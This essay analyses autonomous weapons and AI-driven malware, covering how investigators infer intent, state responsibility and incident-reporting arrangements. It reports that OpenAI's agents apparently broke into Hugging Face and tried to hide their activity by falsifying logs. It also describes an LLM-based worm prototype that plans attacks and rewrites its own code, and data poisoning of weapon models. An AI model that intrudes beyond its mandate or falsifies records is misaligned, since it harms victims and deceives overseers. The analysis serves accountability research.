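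When investigators have the logs, an autonomous weapon's attack can be easier to reconstruct than a malware attack. Those who investigated the loss of a British Tornado in 2003 knew what the Patriot battery had reported and what its operator had approved. A copy of NotPetya contains no such record of what the officers who launched it saw or believed. But Britain was fighting alongside the army that shot down the Tornado. A government investigating an adversary's attack would be relying on records that the adversary could have edited.

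Having a complete copy does not always help either, as Gauss and its encrypted payload showed.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Analysts could read Stuxnet's target check and see which equipment it required. A weapon that recognises targets with a trained model may contain no such rule. The model learns from examples, and what it learns is spread across a huge number of numerical settings, none of which simply means "tank". Crootof warns that it may be just as hard to understand why such a system does something unexpected.

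Investigators therefore have to test the model. Suppose they recover a working drone and show it 300 pictures of buses, and it never identifies one as a target. A model with a 1% error rate on such pictures would pass that test only about one time in twenty, so they can be fairly confident that the drone's error rate on them is lower. But they have learned little about how it would treat a bus in smoke or from an unfamiliar angle. Crootof sees a similar problem for militaries before a weapon enters service. She argues that they should test it in many simulated and real settings and approve it only for settings sufficiently similar to those tested.

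Even perfect tests would reveal only what the weapon does, not what its developer intended. Crootof mentions a Soviet programme in the Second World War that trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German ones ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs looked for the familiar smell of Soviet tanks. Someone who had captured and tested a few dogs could have concluded that the Soviet army meant to blow up its own tanks. A targeting model trained on the wrong pictures could mislead an investigator in the same way, and the developer would hold the training records that would explain the mistake.

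Some weapons might also keep learning after launch, so the software in the wreckage would differ from the software the operator approved. Crootof suggests keeping deployments short, checking and resetting the weapons regularly, or banning learning in the field, at least for choosing and attacking targets. She proposes these measures to help lawyers review weapons, but a ban would also help investigators, who could assume that the learned model they recovered was the one the operator launched.

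Trained models make intent harder to infer, but not every autonomous weapon needs one. Crootof's examples include the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radar transmitters, and a designer can describe a radar signal in a written rule. A drone with a trained model would probably also have ordinary instructions, such as the boundaries of its search area and a time limit. If investigators recover those, they can learn where the operator expected it to attack, even if they cannot explain why it attacked a bus.

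### Damaged data and dead people

The worms mostly damaged data, with Stuxnet's centrifuges the main exception, whereas missiles and armed drones kill people. This settles part of the question of intent, because anyone who deliberately launches an armed drone expects it to destroy something. The remaining question is mostly whom or what the operator meant to attack. By contrast, investigators of WannaCry could not be sure even what kind of result its operators wanted.

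Recklessness is also easier to establish with lethal weapons than with malware once the odds are known, because an operator needs a far better reason to take a 1% chance of killing a stranger than a 1% chance of wiping a stranger's laptop. But it is harder to find out whether the operator knew the odds, because deaths give the people involved more reason to lie.

This difference may not last. According to Undark, Kenneth Anderson argues that cyber weapons could cause far more destruction than "killer robots" and asks why no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign exists. A worm that shut down a power grid could kill people without a warhead. Its operators' choice of payload would be better evidence that they had accepted deaths than anything in WannaCry.

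### Time to judge

Governments could take months to decide whom to blame for NotPetya and WannaCry, because technicians could repair the computers in the meantime. After a missile strike, a commander may have only minutes to decide whether another missile is coming. The F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot battery in 2003 had no time to investigate. This pressure limits how much evidence anyone can collect before acting, so intent is harder to infer when a government has to decide whether to shoot back, though no harder for a court to infer years later.

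The pressure to respond quickly depends more on the danger of waiting than on the type of weapon. China had time to wait for Taiwan's explanation in 2016, but victims of a cyberattack may not always have months to wait. Vignard recounts Edward Snowden's allegation that an American program called MonsterMind might automatically strike back at the source of malware. Snowden warned that a mistake could start an accidental war. Such a defence, if it exists, could retaliate before anyone has asked whether the worm was meant for its victim.

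### Worms that work out their own attacks

The contrast between a worm's readable rules and a weapon's trained model is already weakening. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm built mainly at the University of Toronto. The worm uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches. Anyone can download and run the model without the developer's permission.

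The researchers released the worm from one machine into an isolated test network of 33 virtual computers, which included servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to work through each target at length, whereas NotPetya crossed Maersk's networks in seven minutes.

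The study is good evidence that such a worm can work, but its figures are a poor guide to how one would do against a real company's defended network. The researchers gave every machine at least one vulnerability, installed no antivirus software or other active defences, and let every machine connect to every other. In the main experiment they ran the model on the laboratory's own processors, so they did not test whether the worm could keep itself going on captured hardware. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) quotes an outside specialist, Michael Agee, who called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The study had not yet passed peer review.

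How the worm chose its attacks matters more for judging intent than how far it spread. An analyst who recovered a copy could read its general goal and any limits its author had written, but would find no fixed list of attacks. To learn what the worm would do to a particular machine, the analyst would have to test its model, as they would a drone's targeting system.

Copies of the worm would also be less reliable evidence. The worm rewrote its own code several times after failing to attack a machine or copy itself, so Guan and colleagues checked the machines directly, as well as its logs, to see which ones it had taken over. Investigators of such a worm could put less trust in records like those inside each copy of Stuxnet, and they could not assume that the code on a victim's computer was the code the operator released.

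Worms of this kind may soon be a practical problem. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic estimated that small AI models might be only months away from spreading between household devices without human help, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). They said their estimate of how fast and how far such an outbreak would spread was rough, and an outside academic pointed out that nobody had independently verified the work.

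The Toronto researchers still made the main decision themselves. They built their worm to spread through a test network and left it to work out how, whereas OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face on their own. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, stressed in an interview in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that "a human is launching an agent", even if the agent then copies itself. A person who released such a worm on the internet would have decided to attack whatever it could reach, and could not blame the model for that decision.

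Guan and colleagues also suggest that a state could combine this kind of worm with a way of selecting targets. If its programmers wrote the selection as a fixed rule, investigators could read it as they read Stuxnet's. If they described the target in general terms and used the model to identify matches, investigators could read the description but would still have to determine whether a wrongly chosen victim was the programmers' mistake or the model's.

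## Legal responsibility when an autonomous weapon strikes an unchosen target

When an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target, investigators may never learn whether the cause was a programmer's mistake or an error in the model's output, but a state can be legally responsible in either case. If an army sends a drone to attack enemy tanks and the drone destroys a bus, a lawyer for the victims would ask whether the strike was an act of the state, whether it broke a rule of international law, and whether anyone committed a war crime. The army's intent doesn't affect whether the strike was the state's act. Lawyers disagree about how much intent matters to whether the state broke a rule, but it is usually decisive in a criminal trial.

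### Whether the strike belongs to the state

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 attributes to a state whatever its organs do, including its armed forces, and Article 7 applies this even when they exceed their authority. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

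The rules on state responsibility are hard to apply to a strike on an unchosen target because they refer to what people do, and nobody in the army chose the target. The legal scholar B. Boutin argued in 2023 that attribution needs a causal link between human conduct and the breach. If an operator can override the weapon, she finds that link mainly in the decisions of the commanders and politicians who authorised it. If nobody can intervene after launch, she considers the link too weak. She would then apply Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which normally covers private groups such as militias, and treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction or control.

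Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects this. She sees no reason why the decision to deploy a weapon should be enough of a link when an operator can barely override it, but not when nobody can. She also argues that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", or with a psychological one. The soldiers who launched the drone were carrying out a function of the state, so the whole attack, including the part that nobody wanted, is the state's act.

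A 2013 proposal on cyberattacks would instead recognise autonomous programs as "state agents" in their own right, perhaps with a watermark in the code to show whether they are military or civilian. A watermark might help investigators identify a weapon's owner, but Olympic Destroyer's forged header suggests that somebody could easily copy one.

Gaeta has the better argument, partly because Article 4 requires victims to show only whose forces launched the weapon. Under Article 8, according to the Commission's commentary, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation. An army has little control over a weapon that works out of contact, so victims would have to prove control that the army mostly lacked. Gaeta warns that states could then escape responsibility by blaming software that nobody can explain. Her argument is less helpful if an adversary has taken over the weapon,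 because one state's forces launched it and another's sent it towards the bus.

### Mistaking a harmless act for an attack

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, with exceptions that include self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If a state lets a weapon decide when an attack has begun, the weapon may use force when no attack has occurred. Whether the state has then broken the law depends on the standard of care, meaning how much effort it was required to make to avoid the mistake. Lawyers have written little about this question.

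If the Charter imposes strict liability, a state that responds to an attack that never happened has broken the law, however careful it was. But governments have not always read the Charter that way. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and Britain, France, Germany, Brazil and others seemed to agree.

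The law professor Marko Milanović has tentatively concluded that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state that had to react without time to deliberate. That condition is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because the government had months to decide how the weapon would react, even if the weapon itself had to react within seconds.

A former deputy legal adviser to the US National Security Council has proposed a stricter approach. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a state would have to reach very high confidence in its performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and test it against machines acting as an adversary. The existing standard of reasonableness may already require these checks, or states could adopt a higher "abundance of caution" standard that includes them.

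The same lawyer tries out the standards on armed underwater vehicles that State A keeps at sea to fire at anything attacking it:

- *Faulty vehicles.* Two of State B's warships pass peacefully through A's waters. The vehicles mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both.
- *Poisoned vehicles.* B tampers with the data A uses to train the vehicles. They mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers under State C's flag for a warship, and fire at it and at a naval centre in C.
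- *Competing vehicles.* A's vehicles approach some of B's and use sonar to study them. B's vehicles jam the sonar. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's respond with missiles and sink them.

| Incident | Strict liability | Honest and reasonable mistake | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | A broke the law | A did not, if it can show careful design and testing | A probably did |
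| Poisoned | A broke the law | Depends on whether reasonable security and tests would have caught the tampering | A probably did, unless its security was very strong and the tampering unforeseeable |
| Competing | B broke the law, unless the warning shots were an armed attack | Both probably did | Both did, more clearly |

In the faulty case, A should have to prove that its mistake was reasonable. Even if it succeeds, it may have to pay for the ships, though lawyers dispute this. The higher standard leads to a different result because thorough testing should have prevented the error, but testing cannot eliminate every rare mistake. To be 95% confident that the vehicles attack wrongly in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, A would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error. A fleet that met that limit could still make almost one wrong attack in every 10,000 encounters. If judges treat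 every such attack as proof of poor testing, the higher standard becomes strict liability in practice. To avoid this, they should consider the tests A ran as well as the result.

In the poisoned case, if B tampered with the data before A tested the vehicles, a careful state might have noticed. If B hacked the vehicles after the tests, A's defence depends on how well it had secured them and on whether they could disable themselves when somebody interfered.

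B's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee. Few lawyers would call the tampering itself a use of force. But if B could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles, C has a stronger claim that B caused an unlawful use of force against it. If B could not foresee this, it probably committed only the lesser wrong of intervening in A's affairs. The same reasoning would apply to Russia if it fed Ukrainian drones false positions to send them into Estonia.

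Each side's vehicles followed rules that look defensible when considered separately. The United States does not consider warning shots a use of force, and B's vehicles were in international waters, where they could perhaps treat shots as hostile. But jamming is not very threatening, and A had not given its vehicles any milder warning to try first. Both governments should also have expected their vehicles to meet other machines. So many states now operate these vehicles that such a clash is foreseeable, though in 2015 it might have been a freak event.

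### Mistakes during a war

Once a war has begun, different rules govern the choice of targets. Forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Even if A had no right to start the fight, sinking B's warships would not breach these rules, because warships are military targets. Hitting the bus might breach them even in a war that the army was entitled to fight.

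Military manuals and tribunals often use the standard of what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. Milanović and others infer that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rules on targeting. Gaeta thinks an attacker who makes such a mistake can still break many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. In Gaeta's view, destroying the bus would be a violation however carefully the army had tested its drone.

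The reasonable-mistake view has more support among lawyers, and states have not adopted the strict liability that Crootof and others have proposed for serious violations. But under the reasonable-mistake view, victims depend on the army's own files, because what was reasonable is determined by the test results and the information the commander had. Under Gaeta's reading, victims would not need those files, much as the proposed norm against indiscriminate cyber operations would let victims judge a worm by its design.

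An unpredictable weapon may also be unlawful in itself, if its users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. This depends partly on where they use it. A drone that cannot distinguish a tank from a bus would be indiscriminate in a city, but perhaps not in a desert known to be empty of civilians. The main fault can therefore be the army's choice of where and when to use the weapon, even if the software worked as its makers expected.

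### Why force majeure rarely helps

The commission that investigated Flight 1812 attributed the crash to "force majeure". In the law of state responsibility, the term covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes meeting an obligation materially impossible. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

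Ukraine would have had difficulty meeting this test in the case of Flight 1812, since it chose to fire long-range missiles near an air route. An army that launches a drone with a known error rate has also assumed the risk, since it could have chosen not to launch it.

A would have its best chance of pleading force majeure in the case of the poisoned vehicles, if B hacked them after A had properly tested and secured them. But B could reply that anyone who sends armed, software-controlled vehicles to sea should expect hackers. Gaeta thinks force majeure is the only excuse that might apply when a weapon's unintended attack breaches the targeting rules, but doubts that a state could easily meet its conditions.

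### What prosecutors would have to prove

A war crimes prosecutor has to prove the accused's conduct and state of mind. The defence might argue that the commander directed an attack at tanks and that only the software directed one at the bus. Gaeta answers that the person who launches the weapon carries out the attack, whatever target the software selects. The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes list directing an attack and the civilian status of its object as separate elements, which would make little sense if "directing" meant "aiming at".

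The accused's state of mind is harder to prove, partly because courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Gaeta reads its 2003 judgment as requiring intent to attack, but only recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. A Bosnian court later followed this approach. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge about both the attack and the victims' civilian status.

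The Yugoslav tribunal's approach resembles the ruling in the Morris case, which required intent for the break-in but not for the damage. The International Criminal Court's rules would let a commander argue that he never meant to hit civilians.

A commander who wanted to destroy the bus, or knew the drone was heading for it, would be guilty under either approach. If he sent the drone into a busy town after reading a warning that it misidentified buses as tanks, he could be convicted under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, but the International Criminal Court probably could not convict him unless it read "intentionally" to include the most serious forms of risk-taking. Neither approach clearly covers a commander who was merely careless.

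The International Criminal Court can also prosecute the crime of launching a disproportionate attack, which does not require intent to attack civilians. A commander commits this crime by attacking a military target knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. But the court's statute does not make this a crime in civil wars.

A known error rate makes it harder to decide what a commander "knew". In the earlier example of 50 drones with a 2% error rate, the commander faces a 64% chance of at least one wrong strike if the errors are independent. If he sends 500, at least one is practically certain, although each drone is still very likely to hit the right target. Prosecutors who charge him over one bus would have trouble proving that he knew it would be hit. They would have a better argument if they could treat the 500 launches as one attack and show that he knew the wrong strikes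 would kill civilians.

Gaeta suggests that someone who uses a weapon after it has caused unintended engagements could have criminal intent. But one earlier failure among thousands of attacks is better evidence of recklessness than of intent. If the weapon has repeatedly hit buses in the same conditions, a commander's claim not to have known this would happen is much less believable.

### Is there an accountability gap?

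In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience are bound to make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can foresee. Society would then have to either give up the machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible. Many critics of autonomous weapons make the same argument about war crimes.

Criminal law has never guaranteed that there will be someone to convict for every wrongful death in war, which is one answer to those who say autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. A gunner who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier lacks the intent for a war crime, and so does a pilot whose bomb goes astray because of a broken fin. If a careful commander's drone makes the same mistake as the gunner, acquitting the commander leaves the same gap as acquitting the gunner. If the commander was reckless, the obstacle to convicting him is the International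 Criminal Court's narrow treatment of recklessness, which would also protect a reckless gunner.

This answer works for most commanders but not for programmers. A war crime must be linked to a particular war, and programmers usually write the code in peacetime, with no such link. Another specialist, M. Bo, thinks programmers could still be liable if they could foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta raises the possibility of holding individuals responsible for the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, but calls the idea unexplored. A programmer's mistake could also kill far more people than a gunner's, because the same flaw can be in every drone in a fleet.

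Victims may have a claim against the state even when nobody is guilty of a crime. Gaeta's argument about attribution is important for the accountability gap because it preserves that claim.

### What a victim state may do

A state whose citizens died on the bus can demand an explanation, an end to the attacks and compensation. It can always respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. If the other state broke the law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and the victim must normally ask the other state to put things right first. If the strike turns out to have been a lawful mistake, the victim's countermeasures are themselves unlawful.

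States sometimes pay compensation without settling who is legally responsible. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, but it did not accept legal responsibility. Ukraine also did not accept legal responsibility in its later agreement with Israel.

Force is lawful only if it is necessary to stop an attack, not to punish one that is over. In the poisoned case, C has no need to bomb A if C believes A's explanation and the vehicles have stopped firing. C may shoot down another incoming missile without first working out what anyone intended. C would also have a good argument for destroying the vehicles if A admitted that it could not switch them off, because they would still be dangerous.

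Intent may also affect whether a strike counts as an armed attack. In 2003 the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which followed a missile strike on a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The court was not satisfied that Iran had fired the missile. It added that whoever launched the missile, from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have aimed it at that particular ship and had programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters.

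There is good reason not to take this literally. A literal reading would help any state that releases a weapon without choosing its victims, since nobody could say that the state had aimed at them. A state that sends missiles into a busy shipping lane has attacked the ships there, even if it does not care which one it hits.

### Where the UN talks left responsibility

States resolved none of these disputes in Geneva in 2026. Before the November review conference, seven countries proposed negotiating rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, but the effort failed. States instead agreed to a two-year mandate that allows government experts to recommend whether the eventual instrument should be binding, as Anews reported. For now, responsibility depends on existing law.

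Under the GGE on LAWS's provisional *Rolling text* (December 2025), states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. States would have to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. They should also reduce the risk of unintended engagements by training operators and giving them controls they can understand. The draft does not specify what level of care makes a mistake excusable, or whether a commander who acts recklessly commits a war crime.

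Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) welcomed the line about machines but argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This argument is more convincing for criminal guilt than for state responsibility, since on Gaeta's account a state is responsible even for a weapon that nobody controls.

The experts' chair says that the report they adopted in September still includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained at the same meeting that the report had lost important paragraphs.

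Before the adoption, Türkiye said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which are among the records a victim of a mistaken strike would most want to see.

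## How an operator could show that a strike was unintended

A state whose drone sinks a neighbour's ship by mistake will call it an accident, but a state that sank the ship deliberately will usually say the same, unless it wants the credit. In a report for the American think tank CNAS (2021), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre wrote that a country whose forces are fired on by an autonomous weapon may not know whether the other side's leaders are sending it a message or have lost control of a machine. They add that governments have never been sure that an adversary's human troops were following orders either.

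### What a denial is worth

Suppose 98% of operators who did not intend a strike deny intending it, and 95% of those who did intend it also deny it. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones about target checks. A denial then multiplies the odds of an accident by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A victim who had put the probability of an accident at 50% would raise it to about 51%.

To persuade the victim, the operator has to do something that an attacker would be much less likely to do because it would harm the attacker more. Handing over a weapon's records, for example, might embarrass any navy, but if the navy had intended the strike, the records might also expose its lie. A payment of $10 million would not be enough, because it would cost the navy the same whether or not it had intended the strike.

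| Act | Cost if the strike was unintended | Cost if it was deliberate | How an operator could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting authorship quickly | Blame and claims for money before the facts are clear | The chance to deny any involvement | Admit it only when the victim is about to find out |
| Halting similar weapons | A gap in defences | The same gap, but little else if one strike was enough | Announce a halt and keep some weapons in use |
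| Handing over logs | Military secrets, and perhaps proof of carelessness | The same secrets, and perhaps proof of the order | Edit the logs or leave some out |
| Allowing inspection | More secrets | A risk that inspectors find what the editors missed | Present another weapon, or reload the software first |
| Paying compensation | Money and an appearance of guilt | The same | No need, since anyone can pay |
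| Publishing limits beforehand | Enemies learn how to avoid or provoke the weapon | The same, and a strike outside the limits looks worse | Publish loose limits, or wait for an event that seems to trigger them |

Compensation is the weakest evidence of an accident. The United States paid the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, but a state that had shot down an airliner on purpose could also pay the victims' families.

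A quick admission is better evidence that a strike was unintended, provided the operator makes it before the victim knows whose weapon it was. OpenAI came forward before Hugging Face had identified its intruder, whereas Ukraine did not concede that it might have hit Flight 1812 until outsiders had strong evidence of a missile. But an operator may not know that its weapon made the strike. A navy that has lost contact with its boats, for example, may deny a strike in good faith and look dishonest later.

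Lost contact also makes it harder to halt the weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warn that autonomous weapons may keep fighting after political leaders want to stop, because nobody can communicate with the weapons. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. A victim cannot easily tell whether an operator is unable to recall its weapons or does not want to.

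Logs can be the most informative evidence, but they are easy to doubt and may be wrong even if the operator is honest. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their activity at Hugging Face by falsifying logs. A weapon should therefore keep its records where its targeting software cannot change them.

To reveal any later editing by the operator, the weapon could regularly send a neutral third party a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. After a strike, the victim could check the records against the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had edited the records since the weapon sent the fingerprint, but not that they were accurate to begin with. A weapon out of contact could not send a fingerprint until it reconnected.

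### One strike, two responses

Suppose an island state and its larger neighbour both claim a strait. The neighbour patrols it with uncrewed armed boats that fire only when shot at. One night an island coastguard cutter sends up a flare while searching for a missing fisherman. A patrol boat's software classifies the flare as a rocket and launches a missile, which kills six of the cutter's crew. Nobody in the neighbour's navy ordered or wanted the strike.

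The neighbour had given no notice, so the island did not know that the boats were in the strait or what would make them fire. Nine hours after the strike, the neighbour's navy blames a malfunction but refuses to share logs or other details, citing military secrecy. Its other boats stay at sea. The island's investigators know about the flare but can only guess that it played a part in the strike.

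*With notice and logs.* Three months before the strike, the neighbour published the boats' patrol area and their rule about returning fire. It also told the island's coastguard when this patrol would begin. Twenty minutes after the strike, a duty officer calls the island, admits that the missile was the neighbour's, and says that all boats of this type are returning to port. Three days later the navy hands over the boat's logs, which show an object labelled "rocket" rising from the cutter at 02:14:07 and a missile launch four seconds later, with no command from shore. The cutter's video, which the island has kept secret, shows the flare at 02:14:07.

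The matching times are good evidence that the sensor records are genuine, but an attacker who had waited for a flare before giving the order would have the same records. The absence of an order from the log matters most, but an attacker would have deleted the order. The island could check the log against its own radio monitoring. It would also want to inspect the software, in case somebody had programmed the boat, before it sailed, to attack the first cutter that fired a flare.

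Suppose 40% of operators who did not mean such a strike would give notice and share logs like this, and 30% would offer only the late denial. Suppose only 4% of attackers would go to the trouble of the full disclosure, while 70% would offer the denial. The remaining operators do something in between. The island's belief that the strike was an accident should then change as follows:

| Belief before any explanation | After the late denial | After notice, admission and logs |
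|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 53% |

The strike was an accident in both versions, so an island that received only the denial would be mistaken to suspect an attack, though its suspicion would be reasonable. The bottom row is for neighbours who already expect the worst of each other. Even after full disclosure, they would consider an attack about as likely as an accident, but that may be enough doubt to make a government wait before retaliating.

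These percentages are only about whether the neighbour meant to hit the cutter. The navy could still have been careless, since it sent boats that mistook flares for rockets into waters where ships use flares. The island could use the logs to argue this, so even honest operators have a reason to withhold them.

### The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states consider an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for ships and aircraft. Governments would write down how their autonomous systems should behave near one another. They would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and arrange for their militaries to consult, possibly through a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding.

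Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after five years of talks. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between ships, set up ways to communicate the presence of submarines and the movements of surface vessels, and provided for regular consultation. CNAS refers to its "perceived success" in reducing the risk of accidental escalation. The word "perceived" is sensible because nobody can count the clashes the agreement prevented.

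One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous systems fire only if fired upon. This should prevent them from starting a fight if every state follows it, but a system can still fire first by misclassifying something as an attack, as the patrol boat in the strait did. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of agreed areas, such as airline routes. They expect this to be difficult in disputed waters, where a state that stays out may seem to be giving up its claim.

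The usual objection to such agreements is that outsiders cannot see a weapon's code, and militaries will not want to show it. Horowitz and Scharre reply that other states can watch what the weapon does. Observation can show whether a boat keeps a required distance from other ships, but it is much less useful for showing that an attack was accidental, because a boat that attacks on orders can look exactly like one that attacks because of a fault. A navy can also change the software overnight, so a boat's past good behaviour is limited evidence of what it will do next.

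Horowitz and Scharre see a similar problem with lights or radio signals that would mark a weapon as autonomous. A military would choose whether to send the signal, so it could mark a boat as autonomous while a person steered it towards a target.

States may also have strong reasons to break the rules. Before the First World War, the law on capturing ships at sea suited surface ships. Submarines could comply only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that has to wait for the enemy to fire first may not survive that shot, so a military at war would be tempted to drop that rule too.

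Similar agreements have had mixed results. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite several agreements. But both sides generally avoided firearms, as those agreements encouraged, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the death toll. An autonomous incidents agreement might likewise limit the damage from a clash without preventing it.

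The idea has had some support. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited the 1972 agreement in 2020 when he called for similar measures with the United States, including on military AI. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after November 2024, still discusses one only as a possibility, and no governments appear to have signed one.

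### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The closest existing arrangement is between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date, and InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

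Few details have emerged since. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced using it by late November.

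Specialists interviewed by VOA mostly expected the channel to deal with civilian AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought the governments would be likely to use it if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

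His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That distinction would be hard to apply during an incident, since the government receiving the alert may be calling because it does not know which has happened. Triolo also thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If so, the two sides may use it to admit incidents quickly but be reluctant to send logs through it.

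The explanation for a missile strike at sea might instead go through military channels. China's account of Trump's May talks in Beijing called for better use of those channels, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A single missile from a patrol boat might not count as a major operation.

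### Attacks disguised as accidents

Anything that helps honest operators be believed also shows dishonest ones what to imitate. If victims retaliate for attacks but accept apologies for accidents, a state can attack deliberately, then apologise and claim it was an accident. Autonomous weapons make this claim more plausible, because the state can blame software that outsiders cannot inspect.

The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, worries that talk of accidents shields states from liability altogether. She argues that calling a strike an accident has no legal effect under the law of war, and that "lack of intent does not equal lack of breach". Her examples include the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. She attributes these strikes to faulty intelligence,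 flawed procedures, biased judgment or some mixture of them, and so regards them as the attackers' mistakes rather than bad luck.

Holding operators responsible without proof of intent reduces the temptation to fake an accident but does not remove it. Van Benthem accepts that some unintended strikes are lawful, and compensation may be small compared with what an attacker gains. Suppose a state loses 10 units in payments and trust when its victim accepts that a strike was an accident, and 100 when it acknowledges an attack. Faking an accident is then worthwhile for any gain above 10, if the victim is sure to believe it. Raising the loss for an accident to 90 would deter most fakes, but honest operators would then have nearly as much reason to lie as attackers do. It would be better to treat operators who share their evidence more leniently than those who claim an accident and share nothing.

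Fake accidents, like the drone strikes on buses in the earlier example, also become less believable when repeated, especially if the operator keeps using similar weapons after the first strike.

Deliberate carelessness would be the hardest disguise to expose. A state could send badly tested boats close to a rival's ships and wait for one to attack by mistake. It could then admit the strike at once and hand over genuine logs, which would contain no order to fire because nobody gave one. The evidence against it would be what its officials did before the launch, such as ignoring warnings or skipping tests. A rule that holds states responsible for recklessness is most useful in such cases, since the victim would not have to find an order to fire.
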